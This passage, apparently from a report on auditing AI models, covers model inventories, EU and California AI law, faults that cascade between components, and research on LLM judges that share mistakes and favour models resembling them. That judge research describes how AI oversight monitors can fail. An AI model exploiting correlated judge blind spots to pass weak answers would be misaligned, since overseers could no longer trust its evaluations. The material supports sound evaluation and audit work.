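Erfan and colleagues generated inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. They used an OWASP tool that reads a model's public page, writes an inventory in CycloneDX format and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.31, and no inventory scored above 68.7.

The score is generous because a fifth of it rewards correct formatting. It gives 20 points each for required fields, metadata and basic facts about the model, 30 for the model card, and 10 for links. The average inventory had 100%, 40%, 81.75%, 19.51% and 68.02% of these, which comes to

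20 + 8 + 16.35 + 5.85 + 6.80 = 57.0

Penalties for missing fields account for the rest of the difference. The individual fields are more informative than the total.

| Information | Share of inventories |
|---|---|
| Model's name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
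| Intended use | 0% |
| Evaluation metrics | 0% |

Nearly every file had a description, but almost all the descriptions were placeholders. The zeros are probably due more to the tool than to the models' developers, since Erfan and colleagues collected evaluation metrics directly from Hugging Face. The share with datasets is much higher than the 7.1% an earlier study found across all of Hugging Face, perhaps because developers document popular models better.

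The study checked whether fields were filled in but not whether their contents were correct. The fields it reports don't include the parent model, so an inventory could score well without recording any lineage.

### What EU law requires of model providers

The EU's AI Act makes some of this information compulsory. The duties apply to the *provider* of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Article 53 requires the provider to keep the model's documentation up to date, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

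The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. This information must include the licence, acceptable uses, architecture, number of weights, formats of inputs and outputs, and, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data. The bank could copy much of this into its inventory, but it would still be relying on the developer to report it accurately. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need not supply this information unless the model poses *systemic risk*. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

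A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider too if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

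For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the line is

10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 4.2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning all its weights on a billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/1,400 of the threshold. To cross the threshold, a company would have to fine-tune the model on about 1.4 trillion tokens, a third of the number used in the original training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases.

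Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that if a modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For example, if a developer used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and kept the figure secret, a modifier who could not estimate it would face a threshold 50 times lower than one who knew it.

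A modifier who crosses the threshold normally has to document only the modification, including the data and computation it added. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that anyone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission. The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any further training by that company counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the company's existing duties continue.

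The threshold is easy to apply, but computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. A little fine-tuning can undo unlearning, for example, and merging takes no further training. The underlying test of significant change could in principle cover these cases, but the FAQ ties provider status to the one-third threshold. A company whose modification falls below the threshold may still have other duties, such as telling customers that they are talking to a machine.

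### Audits under California law

The AI Act requires providers to evaluate and test models with systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. The California law would therefore cover a developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for further training.

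Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an independent audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

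### Faults that arise between components

Auditing each component may not be enough to show that the whole system is safe. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors usually test either a model on its own or a finished application from the outside. Testing the model alone misses what happens when components interact, while testing the application from the outside may reveal a harmful result without revealing its cause.

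Their main example is an imaginary chatbot that offers mental-health support to a company's employees. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed," and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combined text as a mental-health crisis and passes on an intervention plan. A language model then writes a reply that treats the situation as a crisis. The employee, who was only briefly stressed, ends up with a formal report on file. The database retrieved genuine messages, and the language model followed its instructions. Even the classifier might have been right about most texts like the one it received.

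Responsibility is also hard to assign, because different organisations may run the database, the classifier and the language model, and none of them sees the whole path. A chatbot may also receive conflicting rules from the model's developer, the company that deploys it and the user's saved preferences, and an investigator may not be able to tell which of them produced a bad answer. Neumann and Singh compare such a system to a blended soup, in which a cook can't pick out the ingredient that tastes wrong. They acknowledge that some systems are more like a salad, with parts an auditor can separate.

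The paper presents no experiment, so it doesn't establish how common these faults are. Some measured cases do support its argument. For example, mathematics scores dropped when Aharon and colleagues merged four adapters that had each passed their audit.

The practical objection is that there are too many combinations to test. Twenty components that can each be on or off have 1,048,576 combinations, and different versions and prompts add more. Software engineers often settle for testing every pair of settings together, which takes only eight well-chosen configurations for twenty such components. At least one of the eight would have both the database and the classifier switched on, but there might not be one that also had the component that files reports switched on. Each configuration would also need many different test messages.

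Agents make the problem worse because, as with skills, they can add components while they run. Neumann and Singh call for methods that trace data from one component to the next and still work on long chains. In the mental-health example, a log of each step would show where the system began to treat an ordinary remark as a crisis. The log could not prevent the first such error, but an investigator could use it to replay the steps, changing one component at a time.

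### Judges that make the same mistakes

An auditor may share components with the system it audits. Developers often use a language model, called a judge, to grade another model's answers. If both models learned the same false claim, the judge may accept a wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Simple agreement is a poor measure of resemblance, because two accurate models agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common. The researchers' measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

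κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models would choose the same answer to a question. If one gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the probability that they agree on that question is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

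Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. They agree by chance on the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and on the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.013, so their expected agreement is about 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.75, then κ = (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

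The experiment used nine judges, 39 models and 8,707 questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the written answers as right or wrong without seeing the solutions.

Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because good models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges, but remained statistically significant for each. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and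 Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They note that their results are correlations and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. A more direct test of the cause would be to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities, but nobody has done this yet.

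Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, combined five open models with two styles of prompt to make ten judges, which had to say which of two answers was better. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. The researchers estimated how many independent judges would provide the same amount of evidence:

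10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Ignoring this overlap can change an evaluation's conclusion. In one set of tests, 28% of comparisons showed a significant difference between two systems only when researchers counted every judge's vote as separate evidence.

Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. The correlation is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68) because each judge made only about 30 mistakes on the 400 pairs of answers. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause of the correlation.

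Accuracy can still matter more than independence. On that test, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

*Chain-of-Models* (2026) also suggests that auditors should consider checkers from outside a model's own family. Having a second Qwen model check Qwen2.5-72B's answers raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% on prompts that contained misleading appeals to authority. A checker from another family did better on three of the four biases tested, but the best family depended on the bias. The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents had a similar weakness, because its analysis relied on one of the models involved in the attack.

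Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, to find out which mistakes they share. An auditor can then choose how to combine the judges' votes before using the judges on new material. Such a set would be hard to make for subjects where people can't reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one.
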